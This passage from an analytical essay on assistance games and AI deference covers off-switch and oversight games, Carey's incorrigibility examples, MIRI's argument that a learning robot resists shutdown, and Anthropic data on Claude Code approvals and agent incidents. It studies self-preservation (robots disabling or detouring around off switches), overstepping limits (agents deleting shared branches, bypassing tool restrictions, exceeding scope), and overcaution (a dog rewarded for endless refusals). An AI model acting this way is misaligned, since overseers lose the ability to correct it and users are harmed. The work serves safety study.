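Tong makes rules easier to keep by assuming that checking lowers the payoff only when the robot asks. This changes the payoff table's entry for acting and checking from −50.1 to −50. Acting and trusting is still an equilibrium, but the human loses nothing by being ready to check. If the two have agreed that the robot asks only about hazardous actions and the human checks whenever asked, they can choose at the same moment without causing avoidable harm.

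This assumption fits better when the human gets an alert on their phone than when they have to watch a screen. The burden of staying ready depends partly on design, so a designer who wants people to stay available should try to reduce it.

If a human forbids an action in advance, the robot can follow that rule even when there is no time to wait for an answer. Some users of Electric Elves forbade their assistants to take particular actions, so nobody had to reply within five minutes in those cases. But such a rule requires the human to foresee the danger and describe it in terms the robot can recognize.

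Training can also imitate a standing rule. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that making one learner adapt much more slowly than the other makes the slower one the leader. If the human's policy starts with checking requests about dangerous actions and changes only slowly, the robot has time to learn that asking works. This would probably reduce the risk of both players ending up in the bad equilibrium, although the Oversight Game's experiments didn't test it.

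### When the robot can refuse an order

A human who gives an order also moves first, but the robot makes the final choice. This arrangement suits a robot that can see dangers the human can't. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models it on a guide dog whose blind handler tells it to step into the road.

An order can reach the goal immediately, cause harm, or do neither. The dog can tell these three kinds apart, but the handler can recognize only the first. If the dog obeys, the pair moves, and if it refuses, they stay where they are. The handler gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for being harmed. The dog gains 1 for refusing a harmful order and loses 1 for refusing a harmless one or obeying a harmful one. It gets nothing for reaching the goal.

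In the backward-induction solution, the dog refuses harmful orders and obeys the rest, and the handler gives an order that reaches the goal whenever such an order exists. The handler can order steps without knowing whether they are safe, because the dog will refuse the dangerous ones. A designer needs to tell the dog only what counts as harm, not what the goal is.

Over many steps, the dog's separate reward creates a problem that Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. For example, the dog and handler might be in a courtyard with no way to the shop, where every step out leads into traffic. Some of the handler's repeated orders are harmful, and the dog gains 1 each time it refuses one. The handler never gets hurt but never reaches the shop, and the dog prefers to continue this forever because it keeps gaining reward.

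Hornig and Mirsky argue that if a route to the goal exists, the handler can avoid such traps by sticking to orders that lead towards the goal. The dog then loses 1 for every refusal until it gives in. This seems to work only if the handler knows which steps lead towards the goal. Otherwise, the dog could refuse a step towards the shop, wait until the handler suggests the courtyard, and gain far more there than it lost.

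The trap comes from rewarding the dog for refusals, which have no value in themselves to the handler. If refusing a harmful order earned 0 instead of 1, the dog would still refuse, because obeying would lose 1. It would also still obey harmless orders, but would have no reason to prefer the courtyard.

### When the robot thinks the order is a mistake

A robot might also disobey because it thinks the human has misjudged what they want. In the box example, suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that the human would be glad to see the box go. Before the robot acts, the human says "keep it" or "throw it out", and gives the wrong order 40% of the time. After "keep it", the probability is still 0.73 and throwing out the box is worth about 1.8, so the robot throws it out.

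If the robot had gone first, it would have acted without asking, for the same expected payoff of 4. In both arrangements, the robot stops relying on the human when the human is wrong more than a third of the time. Most people would still find it worse for a robot to ignore "keep it" than not to ask. But when the robot ignores an order, the human can at least see that it disagreed, and the robot has learned something about the human's wishes.

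An order can also give the robot more information than a yes or no to its proposal. A robot that has to guess which of ten boxes is rubbish will usually propose the wrong one, and a refusal rules out only that box. A human who moves first can name the right one.

Milli and colleagues study what happens when a robot receives many orders from the same person. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot carries out whichever action it chooses. The reward for an action *a* is a weighted sum of its features:

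R(*a*) = θ₁φ₁(*a*) + θ₂φ₂(*a*) + …

For a drink, the features φ might be its strength, sweetness and temperature. The weights θ measure how much the human cares about each, and only the human knows them. The human is noisily rational, so the chance of ordering *a* is proportional to exp(R(*a*)/β), where β is the noise level. Each step has a new set of actions that doesn't depend on earlier steps, so the robot never has to give up reward to learn.

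Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the best action according to its estimate. They measure obedience by the probability that the robot does what the human ordered. They measure the advantage of autonomy by how much more reward the robot's own choice earns on average than the order would have earned:

*A* = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

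A robot that always obeys earns exactly what the orders earn, so *A* is zero at every step and the robot can't do better than the human. If its owner orders the wrong drink 30% of the time, the robot will serve the wrong drink that often, however long it has worked for them.

A robot that learns can do better by pooling the orders. Suppose the owner always prefers the same one of two drinks but orders the wrong one 30% of the time, independently each day. A robot that serves whichever drink the owner has ordered more often over eleven days will be right about 92% of the time. In the long run it will serve the right drink almost every day, but only by disobeying on the 30% of days when the order is wrong.

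Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot acts on the average of the weights it considers possible, and that this robot's *A* is never negative. The reasoning is similar to that for the value of information. The robot can always obey, so it disobeys only when another action looks better even after it takes the order into account. In the long run, *A* approaches the full gap between a perfect human and the actual one.

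The best robot obeys every order only if the human never errs. In that case, the order is the best action under every set of weights that fits the past orders, so the robot has no reason to choose anything else. Humans who err more give the robot more room to improve on their orders, but they teach it more slowly because those orders are less informative.

In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot ten actions with ten features each, and set β to 2. The robot used the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the orders so far most probable. Its advantage rose towards the maximum over 100 steps. Its obedience started near 100% and fell until it matched the chance that an order was the best action.

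The maximum likelihood robot follows the human's first order if any set of weights would make that order the best action. A robot that starts with beliefs about what people want may overrule even the first order, because one order isn't enough to outweigh those beliefs. The maximum likelihood robot also doesn't need to know how noisy the human's orders are, because a wrong value of β scales all its estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

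Everything here depends on the robot having the right features in the right form. Milli and colleagues give the example of three actions with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights can make the middle action the single best, because a weighted sum always favours one of the extremes or treats all three alike. If these were small, medium and large coffees, the robot would never have a reason to serve a medium and would treat every order for one as a mistake.

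### Too few features or too many

Milli and colleagues tested this by giving the robot the wrong number of features. The human cared about ten, and the robot saw between one and twenty. Hadfield-Menell reports the results at three points:

| | Features missing | Surplus features |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Disobeys too much and loses reward | No effect |
| After 10 steps | Still disobeys too much | Obeys too much and misses mistakes it could have corrected |
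| After 100 steps | Still overrules good orders | The loss has disappeared |

A robot with missing features can't explain orders that depend on them, so it treats those orders as errors. Its advantage can become negative, meaning the human would be better off with a robot that always obeyed, and giving more orders doesn't solve this problem. A robot with surplus features has more ways to explain any order, so it obeys more than it should until it learns that the extra features don't matter. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

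They also propose a way for the robot to find out that its model is wrong. It obeys every order during a trial period, which was ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it checks whether it would have followed that order if it had been the first one it ever received. With a good list of features, the answer should almost always be yes. If the answer is no too often, the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimates. (The paper says the test works if "undominated" orders are rare, but it needs the opposite: orders that no weights can explain should be rare.)

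In the simulation, a robot with missing features did better with this test than without it, and a robot with the full list did equally well either way. But the test seems likely to catch only large gaps. With a single feature, only the actions that score highest and lowest on it can be best, so the robot could explain orders for only two of the ten actions. With nine features and ten randomly drawn actions, each action is best under some set of weights. A robot that lacked one of the ten features would therefore pass the test whatever the human ordered, and would begin to overrule the human.

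## Will a robot keep deferring once it thinks it knows the reward?

As a robot learns about the reward, its incentive to defer, Δ, shrinks towards zero. Δ shrinks just as fast when the robot becomes sure of a false belief about the reward.

Suppose the robot with the box of papers starts with the right chance of harm, 20%, then watches the study for eight months and sees nobody open the box. The robot assumes that someone who wanted the papers would be half as likely to leave them alone for a month as someone who didn't, so it halves its estimate of the odds of harm each month. In fact, people leave treasured letters alone just as often as old bills, so the eight months are no evidence and the true chance of harm is still 20%.

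| | Robot's estimate of the chance of harm | Gain it expects from asking | True gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| After four months | 1.5% | 0.31 | 4 |
| After eight months | 0.1% | 0.02 | 4 |

If asking then reduces the reward by 0.05, the robot throws out the box without asking and gets 3.95 less on average than if it had asked. Watching for longer would only make it more confident.

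### Staying on in order to learn

This robot only skips a question, but *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains why a learning robot might also resist being switched off. The argument comes from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, which calls it "the problem of fully updated deference". MIRI directs it at CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded and where researchers work on assistance games.

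A hypothetical robot has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the switch. The robot drops the first theory and considers the other two equally likely. If carrying out the right theory is worth 100 and carrying out the wrong one is worth 0, picking either remaining theory is worth 50 on average, and so is splitting its effort equally between them. If the robot lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want themselves and achieve, say, 60. Shutdown is the best of these options, so the robot should accept it.

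But the robot could also stay on, learn which of the two options people prefer, and then make that one. This is worth 100 minus the value lost in finding out, so the robot prefers it to shutdown if the loss is below 40. The robot can work this out before it has learned anything, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown now.

If people do want red paperclips or yellow staples, they also end up better off this way. But they may want neither. The programmer may have shouted out of horror at the idea of filling the world with office supplies. None of the robot's theories allow for that, so it can only interpret the shout as a complaint about blue paperclips. It then asks people their favourite colour and goes back to making office supplies.

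*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noticed that a robot with another source of the information the human would provide may prefer to disable its off switch, learn from that source, and only then decide. In the box example, the robot might read the human's diary instead of asking. This does no harm if the robot understands the diary correctly, but if it misreads the diary, the human has no chance to correct it.

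Keeping the robot permanently uncertain about the reward doesn't ensure that it keeps deferring. If nothing the human does can change the robot's beliefs, it learns nothing from a refusal and has no reason to ask. But if it can learn from the human's behaviour, it can keep watching until there is little left to ask about.

The robot can watch a human for a long time and still be uncertain, though. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if an action is best under two different goals, seeing it can't make the robot certain of the true goal, even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, someone who treasures the papers and someone who just dislikes dust might both put the lid back on the box. If that is the only sensible action for both, seeing it leaves the robot's odds between the two goals unchanged. A direct question could still reveal which goal the person has, so the robot has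 a reason to ask.

### A wrong sign in the reward

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot whose programmer made a mistake in the formula it uses to interpret what it learns. At each step, the human recommends an action and the robot decides whether to take it. The robot uses these recommendations to work out whether a parameter, θ, is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. One route is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The other is always worth 1.

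Nine robots in ten have the right formula. The tenth has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ. It has the right prior for θ, and it listens to the human, but it takes the first route whatever it hears because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. If the human always recommends the better route, the expected result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

The human would be better off without the robot. Carey then adds a point on the first route where the human can order a shutdown, worth 0, and tries several ways of making the robot comply:

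| Design | Best result Carey finds for the human |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the order | A loss |
| Programmers hard-code the robot to obey | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but a detour avoids the button | A loss |
| Detour, plus a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
| Detour at a small cost, plus compensation for shutting down | 0.9 |
| Detour at a small profit, plus compensation for shutting down | A loss |

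In the first design, the faulty robot expects a reward of 2 or 54 for carrying on, so it ignores the order to shut down. Hard-coding obedience fixes this until the robot finds a way around the button. A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot obey, but it also makes the working robots shut down, so no work gets done.

The last two designs use a simple form of Armstrong's indifference, in which shutdown gives the robot whatever reward it would have expected from carrying on. The result then depends on whether the detour slightly lowers or slightly raises the robot's reward. Carey suggests that a robot might well find another use for the parts of its shutdown button, in which case avoiding the button would slightly raise its reward.

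Another of Carey's examples shows how a robot with a faulty model could pass the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed for catching such models. Suppose the robot records "carry the box to the attic" and "carry the box to the skip" as the same action, "carry the box away", and always takes the box to the skip when it performs that action itself. During the trial, the human always chooses the attic. The robot predicts "carry the box away" every time, gets a perfect score, and then starts taking boxes to the skip. If it had instead confused shutting down with another action, it could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

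Carey chose the numbers to make the point. In the first game, the human loses on average only if more than about 6% of robots have the sign error. At 1%, the human gains about 1.2 on average. The examples still show why the earlier theorems offer no protection here. Under those theorems, a robot does no harm on average by departing from the human's orders if its beliefs about the reward are correct, but these robots have incorrect beliefs.

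Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on as little of the system as possible. He proposes a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override everything else. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if its reward, prior or list of actions is wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible within an assistance game but doesn't construct one.

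### When the robot is right to stop asking

Defenders of assistance games can reply that a robot with a broad and well-calibrated prior stops asking only when it should. Suppose the robot correctly believes that there is a 0.1% chance that the human wants any given box out of 1,000. If it throws them all out without asking, it loses about one wanted box, which reduces the reward by 20. Asking about every box would reduce the reward by 0.05 each time, or 50 in total. But if the true chance is 20%, the same policy throws out about 200 wanted boxes and reduces the reward by 4,000. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, so whether its behaviour is sensible depends only on how accurate its beliefs are.

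The same reply applies to shutdown, since switching off a robot that really knows best leaves people worse off. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports an exchange in which Russell also argues that the robot would start from a weak prior and converge only gradually. He says it would still let itself be switched off, for the reasons given in the original off-switch paper.

The reply assumes that the robot's prior gives some probability to the true reward, which is false for the robot with three theories about office supplies. The reply also assumes that the robot correctly understands how people's behaviour relates to what they want. A broad prior can't make up for a mistake about that relationship. The robot that watched the study began with exactly the right odds and still ended up 200 times too confident.

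Finally, the robot has to be able to do the calculation. Carey argues that reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible rewards is intractable, so designers will have to use many approximations. Each approximation would have to be free of serious errors, including in situations nobody has foreseen.

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how much we gain by having a machine learn people's values instead of writing them down ourselves. Russell compares learning values to computing the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but says nobody knows such a rule. He argues that a robot with a slightly wrong rule will extract whatever information it needs from people and then do the wrong thing anyway.

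They also disagree about whether anyone could build such a robot. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, adjusts a system's internal settings until its outputs score well. This process has no obvious place to insert a prior over rewards. Russell answers that future systems may combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

The reply shows that a robot isn't necessarily malfunctioning when it stops asking. But it assumes that the prior and the model of people are both right, so it offers little to a designer who wants an off switch in case one of them is wrong.

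### Putting deference first

Another approach is to make the robot defer whatever it believes. Nayebi ranks waiting for the human above the off switch, honesty, caution and the task, and the arithmetic shows why confidence doesn't matter to this robot. Suppose the task score runs from −20 to 20 with a weight of 1. Waiting scores 1 and not waiting scores −1, with a weight of 200, so a robot that fails to wait loses 400. If honesty has a weight of 110 and caution a weight of 100, the most it could gain elsewhere is

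2 × 110 + 1 × 100 + 40 × 1 = 360

Waiting already gets the best possible off-switch score, so the robot can't improve on it. The robot therefore asks about the box even if it estimates the chance of harm at 0.1% or zero, just as it does at 20%.

The drawback is that the robot asks about everything. If the chance of harm really is 0.1% and each question lowers the human's reward by 0.5, the human loses about 0.48 on every box, and learning will not reduce this loss.

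The guarantee also requires the deference score to be right. Nayebi proves a version for scores that the robot has learned imperfectly. With the weights above and a smallest possible penalty of 0.5 for a side effect, a perfect planner whose combined score is never off by more than 0.25 would lie, cause a side effect or fail to wait at most 14% of the time. The paper's abstract refers to a mean-squared error, but the proof requires the error to be small in every possible situation. A robot with Carey's sign error in its deference score would never wait. Still, a designer can check whether a robot waits much more easily than whether it has understood what somebody wants, so it seems better to depend on the deference score being right.

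Over many rounds the result is much weaker. A robot might skip one question to gain something later, so the loss from not waiting now has to exceed all the rewards that could follow. In Nayebi's proof, raising the weight on waiting makes the loss large enough only if the discount factor γ is below 1/2, which means the robot values each round less than half as much as the one before. With γ at 0.99, the later rewards could be worth at least 99 times as much as the loss. Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but a cap that shrank them all in proportion wouldn't help, because it would shrink the loss by the same proportion as the later rewards.

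The many-round guarantee that the human benefits is almost useless because it applies only if the robot earns the highest possible task score in every round.

Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the robot's objectives. No general method can decide, for every robot and every environment, whether the altered robot will ever misbehave. People could feasibly check a limited number of steps at a time and repeat those checks, but they could never certify the robot permanently.

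### When the human can't compare the options

People sometimes give inconsistent answers because they have no single ranking of the options. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this can make a robot wrongly discount what they say. Suppose the human values throwing out the box at 10 for the space it frees and −20 for the memories it destroys. To answer yes or no, the human must weigh the two, and the weights may vary from day to day. With weights of 0.7 on space and 0.3 on memories, throwing out the box is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so the answer is yes. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is worth −2, so the answer is no.

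Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person who settles such conflicts in this way looks to the robot like someone who makes random errors. A robot that is certain the box is worth 1 will treat every "no" as a mistake and stop asking. They say current methods of training language models have this flaw, because they generally make people pick the better of two answers and don't let them say they can't compare the two.

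The remedy is to let the human say so and have the robot score each option separately on the two standards. Throwing out the box then scores (10, −20) and keeping it scores (0, 0), so neither option is better on both standards. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, no other choice beats deferring, even for a robot with no uncertainty.

This doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer, because nothing beats throwing out the box either. The robot still needs a rule for what to do when it can't rank its options. The same theorem shows that if the human makes errors, a robot with no uncertainty always has a better option than deferring. Incomplete preferences, as economists call rankings with gaps, therefore remove one bad reason for ignoring people, but they won't keep an overconfident robot asking a fallible human.

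For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues instead have the robot compare options by obedience first and look at the tasks only to break ties. They prove that this robot never blocks a shutdown the human has ordered or causes one the human hasn't ordered. Giving the robot a finite bonus for following the human's instruction to shut down or stay on wouldn't guarantee this, because enough unfinished tasks could outweigh the bonus. If each task is worth 10, for example, a bonus of 25 outweighs two unfinished tasks but not three. An infinite bonus would make the robot unable to tell a good task from a bad one.

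They recommend building this ranking in, because a robot could easily learn it wrongly from examples. If the examples don't record which instruction the human gave, the robot will learn to always prefer whichever was more common in them, shutting down or staying on. They leave the question of how to build the ranking into a real system to later work.

This robot has to obey an instruction but doesn't have to ask for one, so it asks less than Nayebi's robot. It would also throw out the box after eight months unless the human happened to stop it in time.

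Strict ranking is hard to apply when the top rule involves risk. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else couldn't drive to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries a small chance of killing someone. They think shutdown avoids most of this difficulty, since the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot switches off.

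### Deciding whether to rely on the robot

Since a robot may stop asking when it shouldn't, the human has to choose beforehand which decisions to give it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares handing over every decision with handing over only some.

Handing every decision to a robot takes extraordinary trust. If the robot shares the human's values, she should do it only if, whenever she learned that the robot expected something to be worth at least some amount, she would expect that too. If its values might differ, she would also have to agree with its choices once she knew exactly what it believed and wanted. Otherwise, there would be two options that they ranked in opposite orders, and she would lose by letting the robot choose between them.

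A limited set of decisions requires much less. Suppose the human thinks the chance of rain is 50%, and the robot is far too cautious, giving a 60% chance when rain is certain and 40% when rain is impossible. They can buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. At a price of 0.50, the robot buys only when it will rain, which earns 0.25 on average. At 0.90, it refuses even when rain is certain, but the human would also have refused on her own. She never loses by letting the robot decide these bets, although she would sometimes disagree with its choice.

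Better information has to be worth more than the difference in values. In another example, a gamble is equally likely to pay −5, 3 or 8. Deciding alone, the human accepts and earns 2 on average. The robot first learns one amount that the gamble will not pay. If it shared her values, it would raise the average to 2.33. But this robot adds 4 to every payoff or subtracts 3, with equal probability, so it sometimes accepts bad gambles and sometimes refuses good ones. The average falls to 1.92, and she should decide for herself. (The paper reaches the same verdict but makes the gap look much larger, because its total leaves out two of the robot's gains.)

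With larger stakes, a robot whose values differ from the human's can be worth using. Suppose the gamble pays −400, 25, 100 or 225. The human would refuse it, because it loses 12.5 on average. A robot that learns one amount the gamble won't pay, but values each gain or loss by its square root, earns her about 23 on average. A robot that learns the same thing and shares her values earns her about 29. Herrmann and colleagues say she should use the first robot even for a fee of 50, but she should pay at most about 23, since a fee of 50 would leave her with an average loss of 27.

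A robot may also have options that the human lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. In their example, both have the same beliefs and values, but the human can choose from three gambles and the robot from five. The average result is 0.67 for the human and 1.9 for the robot, so she would gain by using the robot even if it kept 1 for itself. Greater reach can also be a reason for caution, because some of the robot's extra options may be much worse.

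The same reasoning applies to the robot that has watched the box for eight months. Suppose the human can let it act alone or make it ask first, and each question loses her 0.5. If the robot's estimate of a 0.1% chance of harm is right, letting it act gains her 0.48. If the true chance is 20%, letting it act loses her 3.5. She should let it act only if she is at least 88% sure the estimate is right. If the box might hold the only copy of a manuscript, worth 1,000, she should make the robot ask even if she is certain the estimate is right, because a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 1, which is more than the 0.5 she loses by being asked.

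She can also learn from experience. Herrmann and colleagues describe a person who repeatedly chooses between deciding and delegating, and sees how each choice turns out. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning method settled on the better option. They caution that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. She could test whether to trust the robot's confidence on a few dozen boxes of receipts, but not on the manuscript.

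## Do today's AI agents ask at the right moments?

People who use AI agents already decide every day which choices to leave to the agents. The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's program in which a language model writes and runs software on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before running a command or changing a file.

In theory, the right moment to ask depends on how likely the action is to do harm, how bad the harm would be, how reliable the human's answer is, and how much time and effort the question takes. No single study measures all four factors for one agent.

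### Does a model know when it is likely to be wrong?

*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* tests this with the Delegate Game. A language model receives a series of hard questions and can answer each one or pass it to a teammate, whose results on similar questions it has already seen. Its goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. Passing carries no penalty, so if the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should pass every question it has less than a 40% chance of getting right.

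The researchers first measure a model's accuracy on the whole set of questions, then compare it with the model's accuracy on the questions it kept during the game. A model that passed questions at random would score about the same on both. The researchers don't ask the model how confident it is, because a model can learn from human writing how to sound suitably modest.

On multiple-choice science questions, six of nine models did better on the questions they kept, typically by about 25 percentage points. The same models gained little or nothing on short factual questions without answer options. The researchers suggest that seeing the right answer among four options may trigger a signal of familiarity that a model doesn't get when it has to produce the answer. An agent working on someone's computer usually faces the harder task of producing its own answer.

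The models did better on the factual questions once they could see which of their own earlier answers had been right. But they seemed to rely partly on surface cues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept passing on questions whose answer was a person, although it was about as accurate on those as on others. Some self-knowledge remained after the researchers accounted for such cues. On the science questions, the odds that a successful model passed on a question were 2.3 to 5.1 times as high if it had earlier answered it wrong.

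These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may be much better at predicting when they will be wrong. The Delegate Game also tests only one of the estimates a robot needs, the chance that its answer is correct. Every question has a fixed right answer, so a model could play perfectly and still be unable to predict whether a particular user wants to keep a box of papers.

### How often agents stop to ask

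In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use its agents, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. According to CFA UK's repost of the main findings, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as users interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on those tasks as on simple ones.

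That is the direction the theory predicts, since an agent presumably has more to be unsure about in a complex task. But an agent that stopped at random points in complex tasks would produce the same figures. To tell whether a question came at the right moment, we would need to know what the agent would have done without an answer and whether that would have been worse.

Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request. Clarifying a request concerns what the user wants, gathering diagnostic information concerns the facts, and a choice between approaches could concern either. So at least 13% of the stops, and perhaps about half, were about the user's preferences, which are what the robot in the off-switch game asks about.

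Of the users' interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context. The user had a fact that the agent needed, and the agent either hadn't noticed the gap or had decided to go on without asking. These interruptions are probably the study's closest approximation to a count of missed questions, though they leave out cases that the user missed too.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupt more often, but they still let more than 90% of steps proceed without interruption, according to The Decoder. None of the games closely matches this arrangement. In the Oversight Game, for example, the human can't stop a robot that acts without asking, but these users can if they are watching and notice in time.

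The Decoder also reports that some form of human oversight covered 87% of the actions agents took in simple tasks on Anthropic's platform for developers, but only 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. More of the work therefore goes unchecked in the tasks where agents have more questions. But complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, so this doesn't show that people check the wrong things.

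Since then, Anthropic has replaced most approval requests with an automatic check. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

An agent can also ask without deferring. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a version released on 1 July 2026 that gave the user about 60 seconds to answer a question and then carried on without them. Electric Elves, the meeting assistants from the early 2000s, had the same problem with a five-minute limit. A user who has gone to make coffee won't reply within a minute, and one who has seen the question may reasonably believe that the agent will wait for an answer.

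Standard tests give developers little reason to improve how agents decide when to ask. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* observes that benchmarks focus narrowly on how accurately agents complete tasks on their own. If a test gives 1 point for a finished task and nothing for a question, an agent with a 10% chance of guessing right gets a higher expected score by guessing than by asking.

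### Acting on a guess

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents did something they shouldn't have. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several that began with a vague request. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent selected branches on the shared server by name and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

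Asking would have taken little effort in both cases, and deleting the wrong thing could have done serious harm, so the agent should have asked even if it was almost certain of its guess.

Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes from overeager behaviour. In an honest mistake, the agent gets the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. An overeager agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find.

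Better calibration should reduce honest mistakes, but it may do nothing to prevent overeager acts. An overeager agent can be right that its action will finish the task, but fail to consider that the user also cares about what it has permission to do. Soares and colleagues made the more general point that uncertainty helps only if the agent is uncertain about the thing people object to.

Some agents have taken actions that a rule already prohibited. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around limits on the data and tools it could use. Such a restriction is a refusal given in advance, so getting around it is worse than forgetting to ask. The cases Anthropic found had minimal real-world effects. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits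 During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

More serious cases came from security tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), with effects on real people and organizations. The institute had given the model an offensive security task with internet access on and the usual safeguards off, so this rate doesn't show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

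In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne summarizes Anthropic's monitoring of ordinary use of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. Even at a rate just under 0.01%, ten million responses a day would include nearly a thousand such attempts.

### Asking is not evidence of uncertainty about the goal

The robot in the off-switch game asks because it is uncertain about the reward, but Claude Code may ask for a different reason. Darwin AI notes that Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask when it is unsure. A model could learn from such training to ask whenever a situation looks complicated, without representing what the user might want. In familiar situations, it would ask much the same questions as a model that weighed its uncertainty about the reward.

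A controlled test should distinguish a robot that asks because it is uncertain about the reward from one that asks because the task is complex. An experimenter could keep the task equally difficult and change only how vague the request is, or keep the request the same and change only how much harm a wrong guess would do. The first robot should ask more when the request is vaguer or a wrong guess would do more harm, while the second should ask equally often. The language models tested by Dong and colleagues did ask more when more was at stake, but the method made them compare the value of an answer with the burden of asking for it. The figures from ordinary use contain no such comparison.

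Failures to stop are just as hard to interpret. In a September 2026 report on similar security incidents, Anthropic describes editing the record of one run to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took the offensive actions. In other cases, models tried to stop the task.

A robot in the off-switch game would behave like this only if it expected the action to be worth the risk and the human's answer to be of little use. From what it wrote, the model seems to have been somewhat unsure of the facts, but this didn't change what it did. Perhaps its training had led it to give completing the exercise much more weight than the harm, or perhaps what it wrote about risk had little connection with how it chose. We can't tell which from the behaviour alone. In either case, making such a model more uncertain would not be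 enough to make it defer.

### How carefully people check

Asking at the right moment achieves little if nobody reads the question. Much of the research on this is indirect. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that most studies record what people intend to do or say they have done, not how much they rely on AI in decisions that matter. Permission requests are an exception, because the software records every answer.

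In Anthropic's figures from March 2026, users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), from August, reports 97%. A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

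Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Early in a session the share was about 17%, and after 50 or more earlier requests it was about 5%. Unlike Turan's simulated reviewer, who made no mistakes until fatigue set in, these testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start. (The decline may not all be fatigue, since the people who got through more than 50 requests may have been the ones who were reading least.)

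In the theory, this is *b*, the chance that the human wrongly approves a bad action, and here it is about 86%. A noisily rational human approves a harmful action at most half the time, so the testers' answers look much more like habitual approval than random error.

In the original box example, asking a perfect human gains 4. Suppose instead that the human catches 13.6% of bad actions and wrongly refuses 3% of good ones. Asking then prevents an expected harm of 4 × 0.136 = 0.54 but loses 8 × 0.03 = 0.24 through wrong refusals, for a net gain of 0.30. If the share of bad actions caught falls to 5%, as it did for the testers late in a session, asking produces a net loss of 0.04, even with no penalty for asking.

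If there is a 2% chance that the box holds a manuscript worth 1,000, asking the first of these reviewers is worth about −7.8, so the robot should leave the box alone. When the risk is severe and the reviewer is inattentive, stopping is safer than asking permission, though designers often treat asking as the safe choice when an agent is unsure.

Testers working in a practice environment had little reason to care about the damage, and people protecting their own projects may well do better. Some evidence suggests that attention also depends on the question. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People evidently engage with plans much more, even though Freedman and Gleave argued that long plans are harder to judge than single actions. But users may reject a plan only as a matter of taste, so these rates don't show that they are better at catching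 danger in a plan.

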